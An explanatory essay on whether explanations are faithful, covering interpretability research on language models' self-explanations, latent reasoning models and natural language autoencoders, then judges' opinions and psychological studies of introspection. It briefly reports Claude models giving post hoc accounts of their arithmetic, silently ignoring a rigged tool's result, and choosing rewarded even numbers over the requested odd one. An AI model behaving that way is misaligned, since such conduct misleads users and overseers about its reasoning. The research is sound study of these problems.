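In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues pointed out that a patch might change a model's answer by activating a normally dormant pathway. Defenders of the method replied that an explanation based on such a pathway still lets people predict and control the model. That explanation may be all an engineer needs, but it doesn't describe how the model produced its original answer.

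### Partial and still causal

A useful explanation of a network leaves out some causal detail, and the omissions don't make it false. A list of all the network's weights and activations would be a complete causal account, but that isn't what people want from an explanation. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. Saying that it pecked because the target was crimson is more precise but misleading, since it would have pecked at scarlet too. "Because it was red" is the better causal explanation, even though it leaves out the shade.

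An explanation can also be right for some inputs and wrong for others. Li and colleagues studied how the model Gemma 2 answers questions about ten similar statements, such as one saying that John fills a cup with beer. One hypothesis is that the model finds the relevant statement by its position in the list. The researchers took pairs of inputs and swapped the activations that supposedly hold the position, in both directions. The answers matched the hypothesis's predictions for only 24 percent of pairs.

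The hypothesis worked well when the question was about one of the first three statements or the last one, and poorly for the six in between. Li and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict from the model's internal features whether the hypothesis would hold for a new input. On the inputs where the classifier predicted that it would, the IIA was 98 percent. "It found the statement by its position" is therefore a good causal explanation of some of Gemma's answers but a bad one of others, and a single average over all inputs would not show this difference.

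Restricting an explanation to favourable cases can also make it trivial. In another experiment, Li and colleagues looked for the part of a Llama model's activations that represents a city's language. Their candidate had an IIA of only 14.3 percent overall, but about 98 percent within groups of English-speaking or Spanish-speaking cities. Swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another shouldn't change the model's answer, so neurons with no effect on the answer could also score highly. Li and colleagues rightly treat this result as a failure to isolate language.

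The explanation that Claude estimated the size of 36 + 59 and looked up its last digit also leaves out detail, but it describes steps that produced the answer. The explanation that Claude carried the 1 adds a step that wasn't part of that process, so it isn't just a less detailed description of it.

### Testing the tests of written explanations

The simplest tests of a model's own explanations don't require access to its activations. In the *counterfactual test*, which Pepa Atanasova and colleagues introduced in 2023, the experimenter inserts a word into the question. If the word changes the answer but the model's explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation counts as unfaithful.

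Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) note in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks* that a model can easily get a perfect score by repeating the whole question as its explanation. The explanation then includes every inserted word, but a reader can't learn from it which words mattered. To fix this, they measure the correlation between whether a word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it, so a good score requires mentioning influential words more often than others.

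Suppose we insert 100 words, one at a time, and 10 of them change the answer.

| Explanations | Influential words mentioned | Other words mentioned | Counterfactual test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question | 10 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 100% | none |
| Long | 8 of 10 | 18 of 90 | 80% | 0.41 |
| Short | 4 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 40% | 0.61 |

The original test scores the long explanations higher than the short ones, while the correlation ranks the short ones higher. Siegel and colleagues found that length also matters in practice. They tested 62 models with 20,000 insertions on each of three sets of questions. Larger models had higher correlations. Differences between models trained to follow instructions and models imitating human explanations were often due to how much they wrote. Across all settings, the original test's scores explained only 6 percent of the variation in a more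 detailed version of the correlation.

Even a high correlation shows only that explanations tend to mention the words that mattered. An explanation could mention the right word but misdescribe its role.

Comparing such tests requires explanations already known to be faithful or unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created them by editing facts stored in a model. They edited one copy to hold the false information that Rihanna is a researcher, and another that she is a lawyer. Both copies should answer no when asked whether she is a singer. The explanation "No, she is a researcher" should then be faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second.

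Their measure, *diagnosticity*, is how often a test gives the faithful explanation the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Random scoring would get 0.5. In this table, the first figure in each cell is for Qwen2.5-7B and the second for Gemma-2-9B.

| Test | Checking facts | Counting objects | Several-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the explanation with dots | 0.83, 0.89 | 0.63, 0.84 | 0.68, 0.59 |
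| Cut the explanation short | 0.76, 0.84 | 0.57, 0.72 | 0.47, 0.44 |
| Add mistakes to the explanation | 0.53, 0.43 | 0.61, 0.58 | 0.54, 0.40 |
| Predict the answer from the explanation | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.51 |

Replacing the explanation with dots worked best overall, but only when the researchers measured how much confidence the model lost. When they recorded only whether the answer changed, a scoring rule that can give misleading results for overdetermined answers, the score for fact-checking with Qwen fell from 0.83 to 0.50.

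Predicting the answer from the explanation was no better than chance. This isn't surprising, because "she is a researcher" and "she is a lawyer" both let a reader predict that the model will deny she is a singer. Asking whether she is a lawyer would distinguish the two explanations, and Mayne and colleagues gave their predictors follow-up cases like this.

The comparison depends on the edits working. In most of the experiments, an edit was a statement added to the prompt, and the researchers wrote the explanations themselves. They checked the edits by testing whether each edited model predicted the text of the matching explanation better than that of the other one. The edited models nearly always did for the fact-checking questions. For a fourth task, on analogies, they did so less than half the time, and Zaman and Srivastava call those results unreliable.

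A model can also register a false statement without using it. In the counting task, a model might learn that a countertop is a fruit and a grape is furniture, then say how many of "countertop, grape, kiwifruit" are fruits. The answer is two with or without these false statements, so the model could have answered without using them, and the supposedly faithful explanation would be false. The fact-checking task is less prone to this problem, because a model that says Rihanna is not a singer contradicts what it learned in training, and the statement in the prompt is the likely cause.

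## If hidden states decode into a valid solution, did the model follow that solution?

A model that writes out its reasoning may produce thousands of words before it answers, which takes time and computing power. The intermediate steps of a *latent reasoning model* are instead activations that it feeds back into itself, and people can't read these directly. Researchers can translate the activations into numbers or English sentences, and the translation sometimes amounts to a correct solution. But the model may have reached its answer in another way, and the translation method may have supplied part of the solution.

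### How Coconut and CODI reason

An ordinary language model turns its final activation at each position into a word, then reads that word as its next input. Two latent reasoning models, Coconut and CODI, skip the word for a fixed number of steps (six in the experiments below) and use the activation as the next input. CODI first passes it through a small extra network. A special marker then ends the latent steps, and the model writes its answer in the normal way.

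Both models learn from worked solutions. Coconut starts as a model that writes its steps, and training gradually replaces all of them with latent steps. CODI learns written and latent reasoning at the same time, and training pushes its activations at one key position to match between the two.

*Vocabulary projection*, also known as the logit lens, reads an activation as a ranking of words. The model has a list of numbers u for each word w in its vocabulary, and normally chooses what to write by calculating

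score(w) = u_w · h,

where h is its final activation after some rescaling. The higher the score, the more likely the model is to write that word. Researchers can calculate the same scores at a latent step to see what the model would probably have written there. The method finds only words and numbers that the model stores as a single unit, so it can miss a decimal or a long number.

### A crossword and a sudoku

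Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, used vocabulary projection on Coconut and CODI models built from GPT-2 and from a version of Llama with about a billion parameters. In one of their problems, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 to finish a sudoku. She solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. How long does she spend? The standard solution is

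10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70.

The GPT-2 version of Coconut answered 70. At the first of its seven readable positions, 3 and 10 ranked just below a formatting mark. At the second, 30 ranked highest. At the fourth, 5 and 8 did the same as 3 and 10 had at the first, ranking just below a formatting mark. The highest-ranked number was 40 at the fifth position and 70 at the seventh. It looks very much as if the model worked through the standard solution.

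To find out how common this is, the researchers wrote a program that takes a known solution and searches for it backwards. Starting from 70, it looks for 30 and 40 at earlier positions, then for 10 and 3 before the 30 and 5 and 8 before the 40. A number counts as present if it is among the ten highest-ranked entries. The program ignores signs such as + and ×, which rarely appear in the rankings.

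The success rate depended heavily on what the researchers allowed. These are the results for the problems that the GPT-2 version of Coconut answered correctly:

| What the search had to find | Correct answers where it succeeded |
|---|---|
| The standard solution, with every number decoded | 54% |
| Any of several known solutions, with every number decoded | 65% |
| Any known solution, taking numbers from the question as given | 93% |

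The other three models reached 65 to 71 percent under the loosest rule, but only 8 to 17 percent when the search also had to decode the numbers from the question. Their hidden states mostly decoded into intermediate results without the numbers used to compute them.

For comparison, the researchers searched for five solutions taken at random from other problems of the same length. Even under the loosest rule, they found at least one of the five in only 2 to 8 percent of cases, depending on the model, so the top ten entries aren't so varied that one could find any solution in them. But this comparison is weak, because the search begins by looking for the solution's final answer where the model gives its own, and a solution to another problem will usually fail there. A stricter comparison would use a different route through the same numbers to the same answer.

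The search also found a correct solution in 24 to 36 percent of the problems that the models got wrong. In one, the task was to work out how much money Bailey had at the start if she received an allowance of $5 a week for 8 weeks and ended up with $100. The correct solution is 5 × 8 = 40 and 100 − 40 = 60. The search found all of these numbers in the hidden states, with 60 ranked sixth at the position where the model gave its answer. But the model answered 140, apparently because it added the 40 instead of subtracting it. Its hidden states therefore decoded into a complete, valid solution that it had not followed.

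Failing to find a solution's intermediate values in the hidden states doesn't show that the model used a method unlike a human's. In a problem about crabs, the standard solution adds 36 and 40 to get 76, then adds 46. The search found 36 and 46 in the model's activations but not 76. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the model added all three numbers at once, which is just as valid.

### Changing a number in the question

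A backward search works only if the solution is known, so the researchers also devised a forward search. It assumes that the highest-ranked number at each position is the result of a step, and lists the sums that could have produced it from earlier results, numbers in the question and other highly ranked numbers. It then tests each sum by changing a number in the question and checking whether the decoded result changes as that sum implies.

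In one example, Ali has won 22 medals for counting and Izzy has won 5 fewer. The task is to find the total number of medals given out, which is ten times the number they have won together. The Llama version of CODI correctly answered 390, and its highest-ranked number at the third position was 17. Both 22 − 5 and 5 + 22 − 10 equal 17, so either calculation could explain this result.

| Change to the question | 22 − 5 predicts | 5 + 22 − 10 predicts | Decoded number |
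|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 17 | 7 | 17 |

The researchers tested each candidate three times, each time changing a number it uses. The candidate 22 − 5 passed all three tests, while its rival passed only the one that changed 22 to 23. If one pass were enough, the rival would also count as verified.

A *verified trace* is a chain of such steps that leads to the model's answer and in which every step has passed. On 460 problems chosen to suit the method, the researchers found a verified trace for 93 percent of the GPT-2 Coconut's correct answers when each step needed one pass, 84 percent when it needed two and 67 percent when it needed all three. The rate for wrong answers was up to 62 percentage points lower. Finding a verified trace is therefore evidence that the answer is right, which is a separate question from how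 the model reached it.

If a step passes the test, the number decoded at that position depends on the numbers in the question in the way the step describes, at least for the changes tried. That makes it unlikely that the 17 was a coincidence. But the test changes only the question, never the latent step. The question could affect the decoded number and the answer by separate routes, and then the step would pass every time without contributing to the answer.

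Something like this seems to have happened in the medals problem. When the researchers changed the 5 to a 6, the decoded difference became 16, as it should. The total should then have been 22 + 16 = 38 and the answer 380, but the model answered 400. The number 40 ranked highest at the second position, before the 16 appeared at the third. These models work from left to right, so the 40 can't have come from the decoded 16. The step passed its test on this run, but the answer didn't follow from it.

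Dilgren and Wiegreffe "do not claim" that the model causally used the traces they found. They regard a verified trace as a plausible hypothesis about how the model reached its answer. They also warn that the traces may be so easy to decode only because Coconut and CODI learned from worked solutions, and that models that learn latent reasoning in other ways may be harder to decode.

To test whether Coconut followed the solution to Carmen's problem, we would have to change the 30 inside the model to, say, 50 and see whether the answer became 90. There is some evidence of this kind for CODI. Dilgren and Wiegreffe report that Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues found that the Llama version tends to store the first two results of a three-step problem at the third and fifth latent steps, and used activation patching to confirm that the model needs them.

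### Control models with the same patterns

Another way to test a decoded pattern is to look for it in *matched controls*, models that share most of a latent reasoning model's training but lack its supposed mechanism. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) did this in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*. Their main control was trained in the same stages as Coconut, but with fixed placeholders instead of activations fed back from the previous step. Another kept Coconut's feedback but went through some of its training stages out of order. They also examined a GPT-2 model trained only to write out its reasoning.

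The first tests used puzzles such as "Tom is a bompus, every bompus is a wumpus, every wumpus is a zhorpus", mixed in with many irrelevant statements. To work out which category Tom belongs to, the model has to find a path through a graph. The Coconut paper had suggested that Coconut's latent steps explore several paths at once, one link at a time. Its evidence was that the probabilities decoded from those steps start out spread over several categories and then concentrate on the right one.

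Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in Coconut, but also in the control with placeholders, which has no feedback to carry the search from one step to the next. The control with disordered training does have the feedback, but its pattern was reversed, starting strong and then fading. So the pattern isn't evidence of the feedback that was supposed to produce it.

They then checked how often a latent step decoded into a correct intermediate result on arithmetic problems. Overall, this happened more often in the control with placeholders than in CODI, but the control solved only 26.4 percent of the problems, compared with CODI's 41.8 percent. CODI's decoded steps also tend to alternate between results and formatting, which some researchers had interpreted as a cycle of calculating and storing. The model that had learned only to write its reasoning showed a similar alternation when given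 latent positions it had never been trained to use.

### Removing the latent steps

If the latent steps produce the answer, removing them should do some harm. These are the percentages of problems that each GPT-2 model got right:

| Model | Graph | Graph, steps removed | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
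| Control with placeholders | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Control with disordered training | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |

Coconut doesn't need whatever search one can decode from its latent steps to solve the graph puzzles. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could answer with latent steps, with written steps or immediately, and found that Coconut was just as accurate on these puzzles with no latent steps. They think its reported advantage over models that answer immediately came from its training on worked solutions. They also noticed that a model could solve a related set of logic puzzles without any search, because moving at each point to the category that the question mentions most often always leads to the answer.

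The latent steps might still contribute when they are present, with another route taking over when they are removed. Aswal and colleagues tested this by patching activations from the original puzzle into a run on a puzzle with a different answer. Patching at the question positions restored much of the model's original behaviour, while patching at the latent steps restored none. Together with the removal test, this is good evidence that Coconut computes its answers to the graph puzzles from the question, largely bypassing the latent steps.

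On arithmetic, however, Coconut does need its latent steps, since it lost 28 of its 35.7 percentage points of accuracy without them. Removing the steps also gives the model an unfamiliar format, which could itself lower accuracy, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe kept all the steps but replaced each with its average over many problems. Their GPT-2 Coconut still lost 26 points, so it needed the information about the particular problem that averaging had removed.

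In the patching experiment, copying all the latent steps together restored more of the GPT-2 models' arithmetic than copying any one of them. In the Llama versions, copying all the steps worked for CODI but hardly at all for Coconut. Copying transfers everything in those activations, not just the numbers that vocabulary projection can read. The experiment therefore shows that the latent steps help produce the answer, but not whether they do so by contributing the decoded solution.

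The controls suggest that how readable a step is is a poor guide to how much the model relies on it. The control with placeholders had more readable intermediate results than CODI but lost only 5 points without them, while CODI lost 16. The control with disordered training did better at arithmetic without its steps. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes other causal studies of CODI, which found shortcuts that carry information from the inputs to the answer and bypass the latent computation.

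Aswal and colleagues treat reliance as a matter of degree. They identified the directions in the latent activations to which the answer was most sensitive and amplified them by up to 100 times. On the graph puzzles, this changed Coconut's answers more often than amplifying random directions did, although deleting the same directions made no difference. The latent steps can therefore influence those answers when the amplification is strong enough. This is weak evidence about what happens in an ordinary run, and the researchers acknowledge that such interventions can put a model into states it would never normally reach.

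### Editing and transplanting latent steps

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) take a more confident view in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, which studies models of up to eight billion parameters. They describe latent steps as "faithful, compressed encodings" of reasoning, partly because a simple linear map can turn them into something close to the activations of a model that writes its steps. They also intervened on the steps and counted how many answers changed.

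| Intervention | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Remove all latent steps | 10.7% |
| Remove all but the first | 8.7% |
| Rotate an early step towards the desired answer | 21.5% |
| Adjust an early step to make the desired answer more likely | 24.1% |
| Replace the latent steps with those from another problem | 2.5% |
| Replace written reasoning with that from another problem | 95.0% |

These numbers support a weaker conclusion than the one Chang and colleagues draw. Almost nine in ten answers stayed the same with no latent steps. The edits changed more answers, but the researchers had designed them to favour a particular answer. The edits' success shows that the answer is sensitive to the early steps, which could be true even if those steps do not encode a solution.

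The transplant comes closest to testing whether the model follows what is in its latent steps. If those steps held a solution that the model was carrying out, replacing them with the solution to another problem should change the answer. It hardly ever did, although the same swap nearly always changed the answer with written reasoning. Chang and colleagues still see evidence that the plan transfers, because the small shifts in probability favoured the other problem's answer in 48.3 percent of cases, against 30 percent for written reasoning. But that is less than half the time, and the model usually still gave its original answer.

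They also used what they had learned to steer the latent steps during problem solving, which raised accuracy by about one percentage point. This is further evidence that the steps have some effect.

### Describing an activation in English

Vocabulary projection produces a ranking of words, in which someone still has to find the solution. A *natural language autoencoder* produces whole sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built these autoencoders for three of Anthropic's Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). Each autoencoder uses two modified copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives a single activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The *reconstructor* estimates the original activation from this text alone.

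Let h be the original activation, z the verbaliser's text and R(z) the reconstructor's attempt. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average squared error,

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖².

The researchers report how well this works as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing h̄ would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

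This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In some early experiments, the text degenerated into gibberish while the score went up. To prevent this, the researchers first trained the verbaliser on summaries in which Claude imagined what a language model would be "thinking about" as it read a passage. They then penalised the verbaliser for straying too far from that style. Its sentences sound like plausible explanations because it learned to imitate them.

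Some decoded explanations contain false claims. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives an example in which the verbaliser quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that didn't contain it. In another example, the verbaliser named a particular chronicle that a text about Korean historical records never mentioned. Readers can catch such mistakes by looking at the text, but they can't use it to check a claim about what the model was planning or suspecting.

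### Why a good reconstruction can contain false sentences

Suppose 70 percent of the variation in a set of activations comes from the topic of the text and the rest from its details. A verbaliser that always names the right topic and invents all the details could still score 0.7, as long as the reconstructor learned to use the topic and ignore the rest. The score is for the verbaliser's whole description, so it can be high even if many of the sentences are false.

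A false sentence can even help reconstruction, since naming the wrong Korean chronicle still indicates that the passage is about Korean history. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim on a relevant subject hurt it more than deleting an irrelevant one. But the results varied so much that reconstruction was only a weak test of any single claim. The rate of false claims also stayed roughly level during training, while reconstruction kept improving.

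*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* describes this as the difference between identifying an activation and describing it. A similar decoder built by a researcher named Chalnev shows how much the two can differ. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), its texts picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time, yet simple probes classified the same activations better. Chalnev took the high figure mostly as confirmation that the round trip worked, not as evidence that the descriptions were good.

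Checking each claim separately would be an improvement. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) checks whether each claim is true of the activation, but explicitly excludes whether the explanation describes what the model goes on to compute. A claim could correctly state that an activation contains the number 30 even if the model never uses that number.

### From rabbit to mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did test whether the decoded text has a causal connection to what the model does. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it would normally complete with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the verbaliser's text already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited this text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both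 versions through the reconstructor and took the difference,

Δ = R(edited text) − R(original text).

Then they added a multiple of Δ to the model's activation at the line break. When the multiple was large enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit". The edit succeeded about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" equally common, and some other completions were odd or broken. Replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

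The experiment supports the claim that something at the line break influences the rhyme. It doesn't test the rest of the description, because whatever the two versions share, including any false statements, largely cancels out in Δ. It also might not show that the model had a plan, since adding "mouse" to an activation could simply make the word "mouse" more likely.

The researchers raised this last problem themselves and tried a different edit. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while its instructions indicated it would be rewarded for even ones. It almost always gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the decoded text and steered with the difference, and the model gave odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't mention the answer it produced. They conclude that the text had captured the model's belief about the reward. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify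 Without Explaining* favours a more cautious reading, in which the edit acts like a new instruction that even numbers are penalised. The activation would then affect the choice, but it might represent the instructions, or be a tendency towards certain outputs, rather than a belief. The original behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it reliably through Anthropic's public service.

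### Decoding a method or a cause

Newer tests measure more directly whether decoded text reveals why a model gave its answer. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) showed the model Qwen3-8B 31 multiple-choice questions. A mark indicated the right option in the first 30 and a wrong one in the last. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading mark and checked whether its answer changed, which showed whether the mark had caused the error. Another model then had to work out from the decoded text whether the mark was the cause.

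Its success improved during the first 100 rounds of training and then levelled off, and a better design for the autoencoder didn't help. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that a model's activations may contain little information about what it would have done in other circumstances. In a study they cite by Karvonen and colleagues, several ways of reading activations, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

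They also had Qwen answer mathematics problems immediately, without written steps, and checked whether the decoded text named a suitable technique, such as Vieta's formula. This happened more often early in training and then less often, even as reconstruction kept improving. But a text passes this check if the technique is plausible for the problem and the answer, even if Qwen used a completely different method. Claude's account of carrying the 1 would pass for the same reason.

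Rewarding true claims and penalising false ones near the end of training made the text more accurate, but doing this for longer made it vague. The rewards could cover only claims that were checkable against the passage the model had read, which excludes most claims about its reasoning.

Decoded text can still give researchers a hypothesis to test. While testing Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic's researchers gave it a calculation whose answer is 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the tool's result. The decoded text suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and relied on it. The researchers then traced the model's features, much as Lindsey and colleagues had done for 36 + 59. They found a feature for "ends with 91" that was active while the model was still reading the question and had more influence on the final answer than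 the "ends in 92" feature from the tool's output.

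## Do legal opinions record how the case was decided?

We can't observe directly how a judge reaches a decision, so the evidence comes from judges' own accounts, their published opinions and some experiments. Joseph Hutcheson, a federal trial judge in Texas, gave one of the frankest accounts in *The Judgment Intuitive* (1929). He wrote that he settled plain cases more or less offhand. In difficult cases, he studied all the material, brooded over it and waited for a hunch, and only then looked for law to support the result. He called the published opinion the "apologia" for the decision, and compared himself to a judge in Rabelais who carefully reads the papers on both sides and then throws dice.

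In one patent case, the two sides disputed whether a device was an invention of the highest order or a mere mechanical advance. Judge Hutcheson announced that he would wait for his hunch. When it came, he ruled for the patent's owner and wrote an opinion supporting the ruling. Both sides accepted the result. By his account, one lawyer did so because he also believed in hunches, and the other because the written reasoning satisfied him.

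Different evidence would presumably have changed Hutcheson's hunches, which he formed after hearing the evidence and argument, but it wouldn't have changed a roll of the dice or the lawyer's tarot cards. He also distinguished himself from an advocate, who follows only the hunches that help the client. But a reader couldn't learn from the opinion in the patent case which features of the device had moved him. He admitted that some colleagues made the soundest judgments, but that higher courts hardly ever affirmed those judgments for the reasons his colleagues had given.

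### Two questions about an opinion

Richard Wasserstrom replied to this kind of confession in *The Judicial Decision* (1961), which is discussed at length in Oldfather's *Writing, Cognition, and the Nature of the Judicial Function* (2008). Like Reichenbach, Wasserstrom separated discovery from justification. A judge might hit on a decision while gazing at a sunset, but describing the sunset in the opinion wouldn't show whether the law supports the decision. Because an opinion is meant to show that the law does support it, Wasserstrom didn't think it was a fault for the opinion to misdescribe how the judge reached it. He did see one connection between discovery and justification, which is that courts have a reason to adopt whichever way of reaching decisions tends to produce the most decisions they can justify.

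Martin Golding later compared the opinion to a scientific experiment. The chemist Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him as he dozed by a fire, but chemists had to test the idea in other ways. Golding thought it would be unfortunate if a judge didn't sincerely hold the reasons in an opinion, but that this would not affect whether the decision was justified.

Oldfather objects, first, that this works best when the law settles the case. Often two lines of authority point in different directions, so a judge can justify either result and hide an improper motive. Second, people who read opinions also want to know what the court will do next. If a higher court regularly acts on reasons it doesn't state, a trial judge who follows its published reasons perfectly may still be reversed.

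His other objection is that the reasons are part of what a court decides. Suppose a defendant could win either because he wasn't negligent or because the plaintiff was negligent too. He wins either way, but the two rulings make different law for everybody else. A hunch about who should win doesn't settle which ground to use, and the judge may choose one only while writing the opinion. I find this the more damaging objection because it means an opinion can be a post hoc account of why one side won and still record how the court arrived at its rule.

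### What the realists claimed

Hutcheson's article became a favourite text of the legal realists, a group of American lawyers and scholars of the 1920s and 1930s. The realists thought that judges rationalise decisions after reaching them on other grounds. According to Leiter (1997), in *Rethinking Legal Realism*, they agreed that judges respond mainly to the facts of the case, and to what seems fair on those facts, rather than to legal rules. In his reading, few of them thought that the judge's choice was unconstrained or came from personal taste. Leiter collects half a dozen versions of the common summary of realism, that judges decide however they like and then justify the result in law, and argues that it is mostly wrong.

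James Kent, a celebrated New York judge of the early nineteenth century, said that he first mastered the facts and saw "where justice lay", then searched the legal authorities and "almost always found principles suited to" his view of the case.

Leiter blames the caricature on the influence of Jerome Frank, whose theory centred on the judge's personality. Most of the other realists wanted to predict decisions, which would be hopeless if outcomes depended on each judge's private quirks. Max Radin and Karl Llewellyn thought that judges recognise familiar types of situation. A judge who once practised commercial law, for example, has a sense of what traders regard as fair dealing, and so do other judges with the same background. On this view, the true cause of a decision is often respectable but missing from the opinion.

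The realists also thought that the law leaves room for choice mainly in the cases people litigate, especially those that reach appeal. Courts accept some methods of reading a precedent broadly and others of reading it narrowly, so an honest judge may be able to reach either result. If Kent could have found principles for the other side just as easily, his search in the library had a high false pass rate, so the support he found was weak evidence that his view was the better one in law.

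### "It won't write"

Judges often say that writing an opinion tests the decision, and Oldfather quotes several who do. Alvin Rubin, a federal appeals judge, described how he and his colleagues would read the briefs, study the record, decide to affirm or reverse, and then find that "it won't write", meaning that they couldn't write a professionally acceptable opinion for that result. A judge who changes the vote for that reason has used the opinion to select the answer, even if the first answer came from a hunch.

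Hutcheson gave the test less weight. He said a judge who can't find a legal category to support a decision will be uncomfortable, and must sometimes "almost invent" one. But he also thought judges should decide hard cases by hunch, whether or not they could give acceptable reasons.

It is difficult to say how often the test changes a decision, because the evidence is mostly judges' memories of their own decisions, and Oldfather doesn't count changed votes. A judge could learn more by also trying to write the opposite opinion. If the judge can write both, the exercise hasn't settled who should win, though it may have exposed weak arguments on each side.

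Many decisions are also never tested this way. Trial judges rule on evidence in seconds, without writing anything. New cases in the federal courts of appeals rose from 3,899 in 1960 to 60,661 in 2003, and the courts coped partly by writing shorter opinions or none. Most judges now edit their law clerks' drafts more often than they write their own. A clerk told to affirm is in much the same position as the clever arguer, and a judge who sees only the finished draft may never learn how hard it was to write.

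Writing can even make a decision worse. Psychologists have found that putting some judgements into words lowers their quality, an effect they call *verbal overshadowing*. Oldfather thinks writing usually helps judges or does no harm, but may hurt when a decision depends on weighing many facts that are hard to put into words. A judge may also commit to one line of analysis on paper and stop seeing the alternatives.

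### What a judge owes the reader

Richard Posner (2023), a former federal appeals judge, thinks judges are seldom open about how they decide cases. He writes that they like to say they simply apply the law, because saying so deflects the losing side's anger and reassures the other branches of government that judges aren't legislating.

Legal scholars disagree about whether judges have a duty to be candid in their opinions. David Shapiro's *In Defense of Judicial Candor* (1987) argues that they do, but its main definition of candor requires only that a judge believe what he writes. Hutcheson's patent opinion would meet this standard if he believed its reasoning by the time he signed it, whatever had led him to his decision.

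Schwartzman (2008), in *Judicial Sincerity*, distinguishes sincerity, which requires judges to believe the reasons they give, from candour, which also requires them to disclose enough of their reasoning. He imagines a judge, writing for a panel of three, who believes that either of two legal reasons would be sufficient for the result but would prefer to rely on one of them. If the opinion gave only the other, every sentence could be sincere, but readers would not learn which reason the judge found more attractive. If both reasons moved him, the result was overdetermined.

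Schwartzman argues that judges should be sincere whether or not sincerity has good effects, because courts use the force of the state against people, who are entitled to a justification they can examine. If judges keep their real legal grounds private, nobody can challenge those grounds. Critics reply that judges on a panel must often compromise to agree on one opinion, and that a frank opinion may reduce public support for a court or make the law less coherent.

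Fallon once thought that judges breach a duty when they conceal the influence of their moral or political views. *A Theory of Judicial Candor* (Fallon, 2017) instead distinguishes a duty of candor from an ideal. Judges have a duty to use only arguments they believe are valid, not to mislead readers deliberately, and to let readers understand how they could think their reasons sufficient. Ideally, they would also disclose the moral and policy judgements that moved them. In Fallon's view, a judge who leaves out something that decided the case therefore normally breaches no duty. The law is sometimes stricter with government agencies and private firms than Fallon is with judges.

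In the leading defences of candour, the main requirement is that judges give reasons they believe, and explaining what caused the decision is an extra. This makes sense if judges can't always explain the causes. Schwartzman notes that a person who is wrong about her own beliefs can still be sincere if she says what she thinks she believes.

Altman (1990), in *Beyond Candor*, goes further and suggests that judges may do better *without* fully understanding how they decide. Judges who believe that they follow the law stake their self-respect on it, and may therefore stay closer to the law than if they saw every other influence on them. Altman compares them to parents who find the strength to lift a fallen tree because they wrongly believe their daughter is under it, and who would lose that strength if someone told them she wasn't. Altman recommends only that scholars stop pressing judges to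 examine themselves, not that anyone deceive them, and calls this the least bad option if this account of their psychology is right.

That condition is doubtful. A judge who falsely believes they are following the law could also become careless about bias. Publishing the argument where judges can read it is awkward too, and Heriot (1991), in *Way Beyond Candor*, asks whether Altman's theory contains "the seeds of its own rejection".

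### Do people know why they chose?

Altman cites a paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), on how poorly people report the causes of their own behaviour. In one of its studies, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. No one mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

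In another study, students memorised pairs of words and then named examples of various products. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide as a detergent. Across all the word pairs, such cues doubled the rate of the expected answers, from 10 to 20 percent. The students tended to give other reasons for their answers, such as that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it. But when asked directly, about a third said the words had probably affected them.

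Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly have caused it, much as an outsider would. They reported that observers who only heard a description of an experiment often guessed the same causes that participants gave. Mayne and colleagues found something similar in language models, where an explanation by a different model was nearly as useful for prediction as the model's own.

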